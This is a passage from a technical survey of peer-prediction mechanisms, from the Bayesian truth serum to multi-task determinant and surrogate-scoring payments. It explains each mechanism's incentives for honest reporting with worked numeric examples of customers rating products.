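The first player always knows the correct answer. The second player, if honest, says A in states 1 and 2, because state 1 is more likely. When the first player knows that the answer is B, she gives state 2 a probability of 0.58, so she expects the second player to say A and says A herself. The second player can foresee this and always says A as well, although their common knowledge favours B by 0.60 to 0.40. Both say A even in state 3, where each is certain that the answer is B.

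If the players estimate an average, such as the yearly snowfall in a city, and lose money in proportion to the squared distance between their estimates, the same chain of reasoning leads them to the answer that common knowledge supports. It may not lead them there if they have to estimate the most likely value or the median instead.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no mechanism can guarantee a strict equilibrium that reveals more than common knowledge unless it assumes something about how the players' information is related. If one player is an expert and the others know only the prior, their reports do not vary with her signal, so a report that is best for her after one signal is just as good after any other. The 2005 method can elicit more than common knowledge because it assumes stochastic relevance, which rules out this case, and because the centre knows the prior.

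## Mechanisms that do not know the prior

The Bayesian truth serum's guarantee holds only for a large crowd. The size needed depends on the prior, which the researcher doesn't know, so she cannot tell whether she has enough respondents. In a small group the serum can reward lying. Prelec's version for finite groups adds one imaginary answer of each kind, so that no answer has a share of zero. With three customers in the running example, the centre compares each prediction with one real answer and two imaginary ones. "High" then makes up at most two thirds of the answers, less than the 71% that a customer who saw "high" predicts. She expects an information score of −0.37 if she says "high" and +0.41 if she says "low".

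*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows the failure with a similar example and gives a fix, which Jens Witkowski and David Parkes first presented in 2012. The fix works for three or more people, but only for questions with two answers.

### Shifting a peer's prediction

Ann, Bea and Cat have each tried the product. As in the original serum, each gives her own answer and her probability that someone else will say "high". To score Ann's answer, the centre takes Bea's prediction $y$ and shifts it up if Ann said "high" and down if she said "low":

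$$y' = y \pm \delta, \qquad \delta = \min(y,\, 1-y).$$

This is the largest shift that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. The centre then treats $y'$ as Ann's forecast of Cat's answer and scores it by the quadratic rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ann receives $2y' - y'^2$ if Cat says "high" and $1 - y'^2$ if Cat says "low". She also receives a score for her own prediction of Cat's answer, calculated by the same rule.

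The table compares the shifted forecasts with what Ann would believe about Cat if she knew Bea's signal as well as her own:

| Bea saw | Bea predicts | Forecast if Ann says "low" | Forecast if Ann says "high" | Belief if Ann saw "low" | Belief if Ann saw "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 0.71 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| **Low** | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Under the quadratic rule, Ann's expected score falls by the square of the distance between the forecast and her belief, so she wants the closer of the two forecasts. If she and Bea both saw "low", her belief of 0.48 is closer to 0.07 than to 1. Ann does not know which row she is in, but honesty is better in both. A "low" rater expects 0.66 from honesty and 0.54 from lying, and a "high" rater expects 0.71 from honesty and 0.64 from lying.

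The general proof is short. If Ann's belief is $p$, saying "high" instead of "low" gains her

$$\big(p - (y - \delta)\big)^2 - \big(p - (y + \delta)\big)^2 = 4\delta\,(p - y),$$

so she should say "high" exactly when her belief is above Bea's prediction. Bea's prediction reflects one signal, her own. Ann's belief, given Bea's signal, reflects that signal and one more. If Ann saw "high", the extra signal raises her belief above Bea's prediction, and if she saw "low", it lowers it. The gain is proportional to the shift, so the rule in an earlier technical report, where Witkowski and Parkes used a shift half as large, gives half the incentive.

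Total scores lie between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money, and a prediction of 0% or 100% no longer causes an infinite score. A website can also score customers in threes as they arrive and publish each group's answers at once. However, if everyone says "high" and predicts that everyone will, they each receive the maximum of 2, while honest customers average 1.47. For groups of at least four, Witkowski and Parkes suggest that the centre fix a total budget, leave one randomly chosen person out of the scoring, and give her whatever the others do not earn. The group then earns the same total in every equilibrium.

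The proof works only if Ann and Bea share a prior. Suppose Ann thinks Bea is a pessimist who will predict 40% whatever Bea sees. Ann's belief is 54% after seeing "low" and 71% after seeing "high". Both are above 40%, so she does better by saying "high" in either case.

### Asking before and after

If people's priors differ, the centre can compare each person's belief with her own earlier belief. In Witkowski and Parkes's *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, the centre asks a customer, before and after she tries the product, for the probability that another customer will be satisfied. If her probability rises, the centre concludes that she saw "high", and if it falls, that she saw "low". It then scores both probabilities with a proper scoring rule against the signal it has inferred for another customer.

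In the running example, a customer reports 65% when she orders. If the product disappoints her, she reports 54%, and the drop reveals her signal. Because the scoring rule is proper, she has no reason to distort either number. The centre uses the direction of the change only to score someone else.

The argument works whatever the customer's prior is, provided she thinks products differ in how often they please people. A good experience then always raises her forecast for others, and a bad one lowers it. She doesn't need to know other people's priors, and two customers are enough.

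The drawback is that the centre must get the first answer before the customer observes anything, a requirement Witkowski and Parkes call *temporal separation*. If it asked both questions afterwards, the scoring rule would reward her for saying 54% twice, and the centre would see no change from which to infer what she observed. A travel site can ask at booking and again after the stay, and a conference can ask a reviewer after she has seen the title and abstract and again after she has read the paper. An opinion poll cannot do this because respondents already hold their opinions.

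A variant lets the customer simply report "high" or "low" the second time. The centre combines this answer $x$ (1 for "high", 0 for "low") with her earlier probability $y$ into the forecast

$$(1 - 2\delta)\,y + 2\delta x$$

and scores it by the quadratic rule. With $\delta = 0.1$, her 65% becomes 72% after "high" and 52% after "low", close to her real beliefs of 71% and 54%. But the centre must be sure that $\delta$ is no larger than the gap between those two beliefs, which is 0.18 here. If the product instead pleased 67% of customers when good and 63% when bad, the gap would be only about 0.002. A customer would then do better by saying 56% beforehand and "high" afterwards whatever happened, because the formula turns this into a forecast of 65%, almost exactly what she believes in either case. The version with two probabilities does not have this problem.

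### More than two answers

Both mechanisms are limited to two answers. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) removed this limit with a simpler formula. If Ann and Bea give the same answer, Ann earns 1 divided by the probability Bea assigned to that answer in her prediction. Otherwise, Ann earns nothing for her answer.

In the running example, a match on "low" pays $1/0.464 \approx 2.15$ and a match on "high" pays $1/0.712 \approx 1.41$. An honest rater expects exactly 1, whichever signal she saw. A "low" rater who says "high" expects $0.536/0.712 \approx 0.75$, and a "high" rater who says "low" expects $0.288/0.464 \approx 0.62$. The flat dollar for any match made raters hide complaints, but here Bea's prediction determines the payments, and a match on "low" pays enough that a rater who saw "low" does better by reporting it.

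The formula requires that people who honestly give an answer expect it to be at least as common as anyone else does. Radanovic and Faltings call this the *self-predicting* condition. With two possible answers it follows from the usual assumptions, but with three it can fail. Suppose a good product gets "great", "fair" and "poor" from 60%, 35% and 5% of customers, a bad one gets them from 10%, 30% and 60%, and the two types are equally likely. A customer who saw "great" is surer that the product is good than one who saw "fair". Because "fair" is slightly more common for good products, she also expects more "fair" answers (34.3% against 32.7%). She therefore expects 1.05 from saying "fair" and only 1 from being honest.

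Payments of this kind need some such condition. Radanovic and Faltings prove that if the centre doesn't know the prior and asks only for answers, no payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium for every prior, even if the self-predicting condition holds. Asking for predictions as well is still not enough if there are three or more possible answers and the centre scores the two reports separately. Their next mechanism, in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2014), drops the condition by penalising people who give the same answer but make different predictions. It also allows answers on a continuous scale if the prior is smooth enough. However, the inventors of choice matching point out that some of its dishonest equilibria pay more than honesty.

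### The limits of elicitation

*Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) shows that if two signals give Ann exactly the same beliefs about everybody else's signals, no payment rule can give her a strict reason to report them differently, even if the centre knows the prior.

This limit is slightly looser than the stochastic relevance that Miller and colleagues required, because it concerns the others' signals taken together. Suppose three people each hold a red or a black card, and they know only that the number of red cards is even. Ann can infer nothing from her card about Bea's card or Cat's card alone, but she can infer whether those two match. A centre that knows the prior can use this by scoring Ann's joint forecast of both cards.

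Zhang and Chen propose a two-round mechanism for a centre that doesn't know the prior. Everyone answers in the first round. In the second, the centre shows Ann's answer to Bea, who predicts the answers of everyone except Ann and herself. Ann and Bea both receive the score for Bea's prediction, so Ann wants Bea to predict well and helps her most by reporting her true signal. If both saw "low" and Ann says so, Bea correctly gives Cat a 48% chance of saying "high". If Ann lies, Bea gives 59%, which lowers the expected score for both of them.

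This works for any finite number of answers and at least three people, including the case above in which "great" customers preferred to say "fair". It requires only that someone who already has her own signal would change her prediction about the remaining people if she learned Ann's. However, the incentive can be small. Under the quadratic rule, lying costs a "low" rater 0.02 on average, compared with 0.13 under the robust truth serum. The centre also has to contact people twice or, in a one-round version, ask Bea for a separate prediction for every answer Ann might have given. Zhang and Chen left open whether a centre that doesn't know the prior can get truthful reports in every case where a centre that knows it can.

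### Betting on the share of "yes"

All of these designs ask ordinary people for probabilities. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the probability with a decision to buy or sell. Each customer answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether she was satisfied. The researcher draws a random price between 0 and 1 for an asset worth the share of customers who said "yes". Those who said "yes" may buy it at that price, and those who said "no" may sell it.

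Customers trade with the researcher, who acts as market maker. The researcher buys from the "no" side only if a majority of the "yes" side is willing to buy, and sells to the "yes" side only if a majority of the "no" side is willing to sell. In the running example, satisfied customers expect the asset to be worth 0.71 and dissatisfied customers expect 0.54, so they trade only at prices in between. A dissatisfied customer who said "yes" could buy only at prices above what she thinks the asset is worth. If she says "no", she can sell at those prices and expect to profit.

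The market maker is essential. If the customers traded directly with each other, each would realise that her partner had the opposite signal. Both would revise their beliefs to the same value, so they would have no reason to trade.

If everyone says "yes", there are no sellers, so nobody trades or earns anything. This improves on the robust truth serum, where unanimity pays best. Everyone could still swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" and earn the same as before, though Baillon considers such coordination unlikely. An honest customer's expected profit is small: half the square of the gap between the two beliefs, or about 1.5 cents for an asset worth at most a dollar.

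A version for as few as four people bases each person's asset on the other three people's answers and cancels the trade if those three agree. Baillon warns against using these markets to ask about shameful behaviour, because people may misjudge how common it is, or with people who think their tastes are the opposite of everyone else's. A later design, in *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021), uses bets on whether an item will be rated higher than a randomly chosen one. In an experiment reported in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024), a similar market led people to pay for information before answering.

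### Sharing the fortunes of those who answer alike

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, reward an answer through a separate task. In the standard version, each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how the others will answer. A proper scoring rule gives her a prediction score $S$. Her payment is

$$\lambda S + (1 - \lambda)\,\bar S,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average prediction score of the other people who gave the same answer, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If any of the possible answers is missing among the others, she gets nothing.

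A customer who saw "low" thinks 54% is the best prediction for "high". She expects other "low" customers to agree and "high" customers to predict 71%, which she thinks is too high. She has to give her true answer to share the scores of the people she expects to predict best. The researcher can explain this without a formula, which was hardly possible with the original serum. If everyone gives the same answer, nobody is paid.

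Most respondents can give only an answer, without a prediction, and receive the average score of respondents who gave the same answer and also made a prediction. The group must have at least two more people than there are possible answers, so a yes-or-no question needs at least four people.

The separate task can also be something other than a prediction. For example, a company testing a new product could let each respondent choose a gift from a list, then give her either her own choice or the choice of someone who rated the product the same way. This works if people with similar ratings like similar gifts. Cvitanić and colleagues recommend tasks other than prediction where one group is known to predict better than others. If a survey about occupations used a prediction task, respondents might claim to be labour economists to share the economists' scores.

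Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked Warsaw residents how much extra tax they would pay for solar panels in public spaces, and linked the answers to a question about a good that was really for sale. The survey could replace a respondent's offer for that good with the offer of someone who had named a similar amount for the panels. People stated significantly higher amounts for the panels than in an ordinary survey. The method therefore changes answers, but nobody knows what the panels were worth to the respondents. The higher amounts are not necessarily more honest, because hypothetical questions had made people too generous in the arts-donation experiments with the truth serum.

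### What each design asks for

| Mechanism | What the reporter gives | Possible answers | Smallest group | What reporters must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original truth serum** | Answer and prediction | Any number | Large, size unknown | Common prior |
| **Robust truth serum** | Answer and prediction | Two | 3 | Common prior |
| **Before and after** | Probability before, probability or answer after | Two | 2 | No common prior |
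| **Radanovic and Faltings (2013)** | Answer and prediction | Any number | 2 | Common prior that meets the self-predicting condition |
| **Zhang and Chen** | Answer, then prediction after seeing another's answer | Any number | 3 | Common prior |
| **Bayesian market** | Answer and decision to trade | Two | 4 | Common prior, at least roughly |
| **Choice matching** | Answer and, from some people, a prediction or other choice | Any number | Answers plus 2 | Common prior, at least roughly |

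Only the before-and-after mechanism works without a common prior. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists several of the others under "no common prior", but their proofs assume one, though the centre doesn't need to know it. Bayesian markets and choice matching still work if people's priors differ somewhat, as long as each person's expectations are closer to those of people who share her answer than to those of people who don't.

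Among mechanisms that allow more than two answers, choice matching makes the weakest assumptions when the payer has a single new question and people already hold their opinions. A shop that can reach customers before they try a product can ask them both before and after, which removes the need to assume a common prior. In both cases, the payer doesn't know the prior, so she asks people for something besides their answer. If she has many similar questions, she can instead use the answers to estimate how one person's reports relate to another's.

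## Scoring across many tasks and paying for mutual information

A shop usually has many products to rate. If the same people rate a batch of similar ones, the shop can use their reports to measure how often each person says "high" and how often two people agree. It then needs neither a known prior nor the raters' predictions.

### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, looked for a payment that raters could not collect by always giving the same answer. When two raters agree about a single product, the shop can't tell whether they both tried it or both say "high" about everything. It can tell if they rate several products, because lazy raters' ratings of different products match as often as their ratings of the same product.

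Suppose Ann and Bea both rate product 1. Ann also rates product 2, and Bea rates product 3. If $a$ stands for Ann's reports and $b$ for Bea's, Ann's payment for product 1 is

$$\mathbf{1}[a_1 = b_1] - \mathbf{1}[a_2 = b_3],$$

where each bracket is worth 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. In a longer version, the second term is the rate at which the two would agree by chance, given how often each says "high" about other products.

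In the running example, honest raters agree about the same product with probability $0.4625 + 0.1625 = 0.625$ and about different products with probability $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, so they earn $0.625 - 0.545 = 0.08$ on average. If both always say "high", they agree in both cases and earn $1 - 1 = 0$. A rater who tosses a coin also earns zero on average, whatever the coin's bias and whatever her peer does.

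Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, raters who saw "low" no longer have a reason to hide it, because the more popular answer matches more often but also brings a larger expected deduction. The mechanism uses each of Ann's reports twice, once to pay her if it matches Bea's report on the same product and once to deduct the same amount if it matches Bea's report on an unrelated product. If Ann saw "low" and says so, Bea's report matches with probability 0.464 on the same product and 0.35 on an unrelated one, so the report adds 0.114 to Ann's expected payment. If she says "high" instead, the probabilities are 0.536 and 0.65, so she loses 0.114. After seeing "high", she gains 0.062 by reporting it and loses 0.062 by saying "low".

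If trying a product takes a dollar's worth of effort, the shop has to multiply the payments by 12.5. Ann then wins $12.50 for about 28% of products, loses $12.50 for 20% and gets nothing for the rest. Adding $12.50 to every payment, so that she never owes anything, raises her average payment to $13.50. Under the logarithmic rule, the same guarantee cost $25.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anybody more. This holds even if raters differ in ability, choose at random or treat their tasks differently, as long as each is right at least half the time when she makes an effort. A rater who always gives the same report earns nothing, even when her peer is honest, so a small chance of being paired with a trusted rater makes effort worthwhile if the payments are large enough. With the logarithmic payments, more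 than 80% of the peers had to be trusted raters.

The reward for honesty shrinks when nearly all products are of the same type. If 95% of the products were good instead of half, honest raters would earn only 0.015. The shop therefore needs to know roughly how its products split between good and bad before it can set the payments.

### When one answer makes another more likely

With three or more answers, paying for exact matches can fail again. Take the earlier example in which a good product gets "great", "fair" and "poor" from 60%, 35% and 5% of customers, a bad one gets them from 10%, 30% and 60%, and the two types are equally likely. For each pair of answers, let

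$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i, j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

be the probability that two raters see $i$ and $j$ in the same product, minus the probability that they see them in different products:

| | Peer saw "great" | Peer saw "fair" | Peer saw "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great** | +0.0625 | +0.0063 | −0.0688 |
| **Fair** | +0.0063 | +0.0006 | −0.0069 |
| **Poor** | −0.0688 | −0.0069 | +0.0756 |

"Great" and "fair" tend to occur together, so a rater who saw "fair" gains about ten times as much by saying "great" as by telling the truth. If both raters say "great" whenever they see "great" or "fair", each earns 0.151 on average, compared with 0.139 if both report honestly.

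Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, show that exact matching is safe when one person's answer makes every different answer less likely from the next person. This condition is plausible for a question such as whether the animal in a photo swims, flies or walks, but much less so for grades, because a grader who gives an essay two points out of five has reason to expect a three from the next grader. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 peer grades from a large online course platform, covering 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

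Their *correlated agreement* mechanism counts two answers as a match whenever they are positively correlated. Let $S(i,j)$ be 1 if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Ann's payment for product 1 is

$$S(a_1, b_1) - S(a_2, b_3).$$

If Ann reports $F(i)$ after seeing $i$, and Bea reports $G(j)$ after seeing $j$, the average payment is

$$\sum_{i,j} \Delta_{ij}\, S\big(F(i), G(j)\big).$$

Because $S$ is 0 or 1, this sum cannot exceed the total of the positive entries in the table, and honest raters earn that total. If Ann always gives the same answer, $S$ does not depend on what she saw, so the entries in each column cancel and she earns zero. With two positively correlated answers, as in the running example, the mechanism is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

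Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthful*, meaning that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that ignores the signal. Some dishonest strategies may still pay the same as honesty. In the table above, the rows for "great" and "fair" have the same signs, so the mechanism treats the two answers as interchangeable. Honest raters now earn 0.151, and raters who call every "fair" product "great" earn the same amount. The shop can rely on the mechanism to make people try the product, but not to make them distinguish "great" from "fair".

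Roughly half of the 104 grading questions had no interchangeable answers. For instance, if a grade of one is positively correlated with ones and twos, and a grade of two with ones, twos and threes, their rows of signs differ, and a grader who reports both as the same grade loses money. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that no other payment of this form can make honesty the only best strategy in more cases if it uses only the signs of $\Delta$. For some distributions, knowing the exact values of $\Delta$ would not help either.

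### Learning the signs from the reports

A shop that doesn't know which answers are positively correlated can estimate this from the reports. It splits the products at random into two halves and scores each half using the signs of the correlations estimated from the other. A rater's report about a product then can't affect the table used to score that product.

Raters could still distort the table through their reports on the other half. Shnayder and colleagues show that even if raters could choose any table of zeros and ones, along with any strategies, they would earn at most the total of the positive entries. They can earn that much by being honest and letting the shop learn the right table. With enough products, no strategy beats honesty by more than a small amount. The number needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers and with the inverse square of the tolerated gain,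 so halving the tolerated gain takes four times as many products.

The shop is most likely to get a sign wrong when the entry is close to zero, which is also when the error matters least. The entry for two "fair" ratings is only 0.0006, so getting its sign wrong would change the average payment by only 0.0006.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a mechanism that learns the prior over many rounds. Its payments are designed to keep honest reporting worthwhile while the shop's estimate of the prior is still inaccurate.

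### Mutual information as a payment

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a principle behind these payments. A rater who lies, guesses or leaves things out is processing her signal before she reports it, which information theorists call *garbling*. Garbling can destroy information about what the peer saw but cannot create any, a result known as the *data processing inequality*. If the shop pays Ann according to how much information her reports carry about Bea's, Ann cannot gain by garbling her signal.

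Claude Shannon's *mutual information* is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Start with a single pair of reports. If Ann reports $i$ and Bea reports $j$, their *pointwise mutual information* is

$$\ln \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

It is positive if the pair occurs more often than it would by chance. In the running example, it is $\ln(0.4625/0.4225) \approx 0.090$ for two "high" reports, $\ln(0.1625/0.1225) \approx 0.283$ for two "low" reports, and $\ln(0.1875/0.2275) \approx -0.193$ if the raters disagree. Mutual information is the average over all pairs:

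$$0.4625 \times 0.090 + 0.1625 \times 0.283 - 0.375 \times 0.193 \approx 0.015.$$

The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The amount is small because one customer's experience is weak evidence of another's.

These payments are closely related to the 2005 method. The pointwise value equals $\ln P(j \mid i) - \ln P(j)$, the logarithmic score for Ann's implied forecast minus a term she cannot influence. If the shop calculated fixed values from old, honest reports, raters could again earn more by always saying "high". They would receive 0.090 each time, six times what honest raters earn. The shop therefore has to calculate the probabilities from the reports it is paying for. When everybody says "high", the probability of that pair and the product of the two shares both equal 1, so the payment is $\ln 1 = 0$.

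But a small batch of reports gives a poor estimate. Suppose Ann and Bea toss fair coins instead of trying two products. A quarter of the time, each of them reports one "high" and one "low", and their reports then look perfectly related, with an estimated mutual information of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. On average they earn 0.17, over ten times the true mutual information between honest raters' reports.

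No payment formula based on a fixed number of tasks can remove this error completely. The probability of any particular sequence of reports on $k$ products is found by multiplying $k$ entries of the joint table, so the expected value of any payment based on those reports is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the entries. Shannon mutual information contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so the expected payment cannot equal it for every joint table.

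The shop can use a different measure. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) follows Kong and Schoenebeck in calling any measure "mutual information" if it is zero for unrelated reports and neither rater can increase it by garbling their own reports. The shop needs such a measure that is also a polynomial.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found one in the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with two rows, it is the product of the entries on one diagonal minus the product on the other. For the joint table of the running example, it is

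$$0.4625 \times 0.1625 - 0.1875^2 = 0.04.$$

It would be zero if the raters' signals were independent. With two possible answers, it also equals the covariance of the two signals, and honest raters earn twice this amount under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment.

Suppose Ann tells the truth with probability $x$ after seeing "high" and with probability $y$ after seeing "low". Her strategy is itself a table, whose determinant is $x + y - 1$. The table of reports is a matrix product of her strategy, the table of signals and Bea's strategy, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants:

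$$\det(\text{reports}) = \det(\text{Ann's strategy}) \times 0.04 \times \det(\text{Bea's strategy}).$$

The determinant of a strategy lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 for honesty, 0 for a constant report and −1 for swapping the labels. The mechanism pays an estimate of the *square* of the report table's determinant, so Ann's strategy contributes a factor between 0 and 1. Honesty makes that factor 1 whatever Bea does, so it is a *dominant* strategy. In earlier sections, honesty was only the best reply to honesty.

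To estimate the square, the shop divides the products into two groups and counts how often each pair of reports occurred in each group. It calculates the determinant of each table of counts, multiplies the two determinants, and pays Ann the result. Each determinant is, on average, a fixed multiple of the true one. The determinants are independent because the groups have no products in common, so Ann's average payment is a fixed multiple of the square.

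With four products, each group contains two. A group's determinant is 1 if both raters called the same product "high" and the other "low", −1 if each gave one "high" and one "low" but in opposite order, and zero otherwise. For honest raters the determinant averages $2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$, so the payment averages $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. Squaring the determinant of a single group would not work, because it would also reward opposite orders. Coin-tossers would then earn 0.25 on average and honest raters only 0.22.

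The following table compares average payments in the running example. The mutual information column gives exact Shannon values, which a shop can only approximate.

| What the raters do | Agreement beyond chance | Mutual information | Determinant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.0064 |
| **Ann hides a fifth of her complaints** | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.0041 |
| **Both hide a fifth of their complaints** | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.0026 |
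| **Ann always says "high"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only Ann swaps the labels** | −0.080 | 0.015 | 0.0064 |
| **Both swap the labels** | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.0064 |

All three measures penalise hiding complaints, which the 2005 method could reward. Swapping the labels loses no information, so mutual information and the determinant reward it as much as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment penalises a rater who swaps alone, but honesty is not a dominant strategy under it, because a rater whose peer swaps does best by swapping too.

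The determinant mechanism needs at least as many products in each of its two groups as there are possible answers, since a smaller group always has a determinant of zero. For $C$ answers, it needs at least $2C$ products, which is four for "high" and "low" or ten for a five-star scale. Kong describes it as the first mechanism to make honesty dominant with a finite number of tasks and no knowledge of the prior. The raters also don't need to share a prior, as long as they all think the products are alike before anyone tries them.

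The payments vary widely, though. With four products, honest raters receive nothing about 95% of the time. To cover a dollar of effort per product, the shop would have to multiply the payments by 625, and Ann would win or lose $625 in about one batch out of twenty. On a five-star scale with ten products, even two raters who always agree and are equally likely to give each rating would be paid in only about one batch out of 680. Larger batches make payments more frequent.

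Kong's proof also leaves out effort. With four products, a rater who knows how the shop has paired them can try only one in each pair and report the opposite rating for the other. She does half the work and still earns 0.0064 on average if her peer is honest.

Kong also uses the payments to rank raters, for example to find the best graders among students. If at least three raters give informative reports and their signals are independent given the truth, the difference between two raters' average payments is proportional to the difference in how closely their reports follow the truth, measured by the squared determinant. The shop can therefore rank raters without learning the truth, though it may need many products before chance differences in payments average out.

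### The smallest possible number of tasks

Aznag and colleagues prove that three tasks are never enough for a payment with these properties. The average payment must be zero whenever the reports are unrelated, and it can never be negative, because a rater can garble her reports into noise. With two possible answers, the reports are unrelated exactly when the determinant is zero. The determinant changes sign there, so a polynomial that is zero at those points and never negative must be divisible by the determinant squared. The squared determinant has degree four, but the average payment from three tasks has degree at most three.

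With four or five tasks and two possible answers, the squared determinant is the only such measure, up to a constant factor. With six tasks, others become possible. Aznag and colleagues also reduce the variation in payments by averaging over every order of the tasks, so the result doesn't depend on how the shop grouped them. If the number of tasks can vary at random, a different measure, based on the quadratic scoring rule, needs fewer than three tasks on average.

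Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism needs only three tasks in total because it has a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the raters' signals are positively correlated, and a rater whose peer swaps the labels can gain by swapping them too.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the lower bound to longer lists of answers and shows that $2C$ tasks are necessary as well as sufficient. It also covers raters with lists of different lengths. If Ann gives one to five stars and Bea only a thumbs up or down, for example, no payment based on a fixed number of tasks can satisfy the requirements and give Ann anything on average. This is because a table in which Ann never uses one of her answers must have a value of zero. Any table with more rows than columns is a garbled version of such a table, and garbling cannot raise the value, so its value must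 be zero too.

The determinant has a related weakness even when the lists are equally long. In the example with "great", "fair" and "poor", products come in only two types, so a rater's beliefs about her peer all lie on a line, and the determinant of the three-by-three table is zero. Honest raters would earn nothing on average, even though their reports are related. Kong offers a four-task payment based on the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$, a sum that equals 0.019 in this example. This payment has a weaker guarantee, which covers raters who relabel their answers, ignore their signals or mix the two, but not every way of garbling.

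### Raters who differ

If Bea reports honestly but tends to dislike the restaurants Ann likes, paying for matching answers gives Ann a reason to misreport. Correlated agreement can count "high" from Ann and "low" from Bea as a match if the shop knows or learns the signs of the correlations between their answers. The determinant mechanism needs no adjustment, because the determinants for both groups of tasks are negative on average, which makes their product positive on average.

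Learning a separate table for every pair of raters takes a lot of data. In 2017, Arpit Agarwal, Debmalya Mandal, David Parkes and Nisarg Shah proposed sorting raters into a few clusters by how they report and learning one table for each pair of clusters.

*Surrogate scoring rules*, which Yang Liu and colleagues developed, take differences in accuracy into account directly. They treat the peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth and correct for the noise. Suppose Ann reports a probability $p$ that the product is good, and let $S(p, \cdot)$ be a proper scoring rule. Bea says "low" about a good product with probability $e_g = 0.15$ and "high" about a bad one with probability $e_b = 0.45$. If Bea says "high", Ann's payment is

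$$\frac{(1 - e_b)\,S(p, \text{good}) - e_g\,S(p, \text{bad})}{1 - e_g - e_b} = 1.375\,S(p, \text{good}) - 0.375\,S(p, \text{bad}).$$

If Bea says "low", Ann's payment is $2.125\,S(p, \text{bad}) - 1.125\,S(p, \text{good})$. When the product is good, Bea says "high" 85% of the time, and Ann's average payment is $S(p, \text{good})$. When the product is bad, her average payment is $S(p, \text{bad})$. Ann's expected payment is therefore the same as if the shop had scored her against the truth.

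A less accurate or less honest peer has higher error rates, but the correction accounts for them, so honesty is still Ann's best strategy as long as Bea's reports carry some information. The shop has to estimate the error rates from many tasks, so in practice the guarantee is approximate. The shop also needs some prior knowledge, because the reports alone would fit equally well with "good" and "bad" swapped. Both this method and the ranking of graders assume that raters' errors are independent given the truth.

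### Limits on what the payments can elicit

Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, asked when a payment can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. One condition is that the shop must not consider two tables possible if they differ only by a swap of Ann's labels. Suppose it considers both the running example's table and the same table with Ann's "high" and "low" exchanged. An honest Ann under the first table sends the same reports as an Ann who swaps her labels under the second, and vice versa. She must be paid the same for the same reports, so no payment can make honesty strictly best under both tables, however many tasks there are. Dasgupta and Ghosh rule out one of the tables in advance by assuming that signals are positively correlated.

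Zheng and colleagues also work out exactly what is possible if the shop pays separately for each report, as it does under correlated agreement but not under the determinant mechanism. In the running example with one product, the 2005 method needs a break-even point between the two raters' beliefs, so the shop must know roughly where those beliefs lie. With many products, the shop can use the share of "high" reports, here 0.65, as the break-even point. If signals are positively correlated, a rater who saw "high" expects more than that share and one who saw "low" expects less, whatever the prior.

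Sometimes the shop would like to know what a rater believes about the product, rather than what she saw. If it knows the prior probability $\mu$ of each type, and signals are independent given the type, it can use another payment by Kong and Schoenebeck. For two raters who report the probabilities $r$ and $r'$ for each type $\omega$, each receives

$$\ln \sum_{\omega} \frac{r(\omega)\, r'(\omega)}{\mu(\omega)}.$$

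Two raters who saw "high" each give the good type a probability of 0.654. The sum is $(0.654^2 + 0.346^2)/0.5 \approx 1.095$, and its logarithm is 0.090, the same pointwise mutual information as before. Zheng and colleagues prove that in this setting, this mechanism works whenever any other does.

They also show that the shop sometimes has to ask for the whole distribution, even if it only wants each rater's estimate of the average. For example, with three quality levels, two raters, and some uncertainty about how signals depend on quality, no payment that treats each report separately can elicit the average alone.

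### Bonuses and grades

All these guarantees concern average scores, so they assume that a rater values each extra point equally. But employers often pay a bonus for scores above a threshold, and students care more about their letter grade than about the points behind it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) examines such cases.

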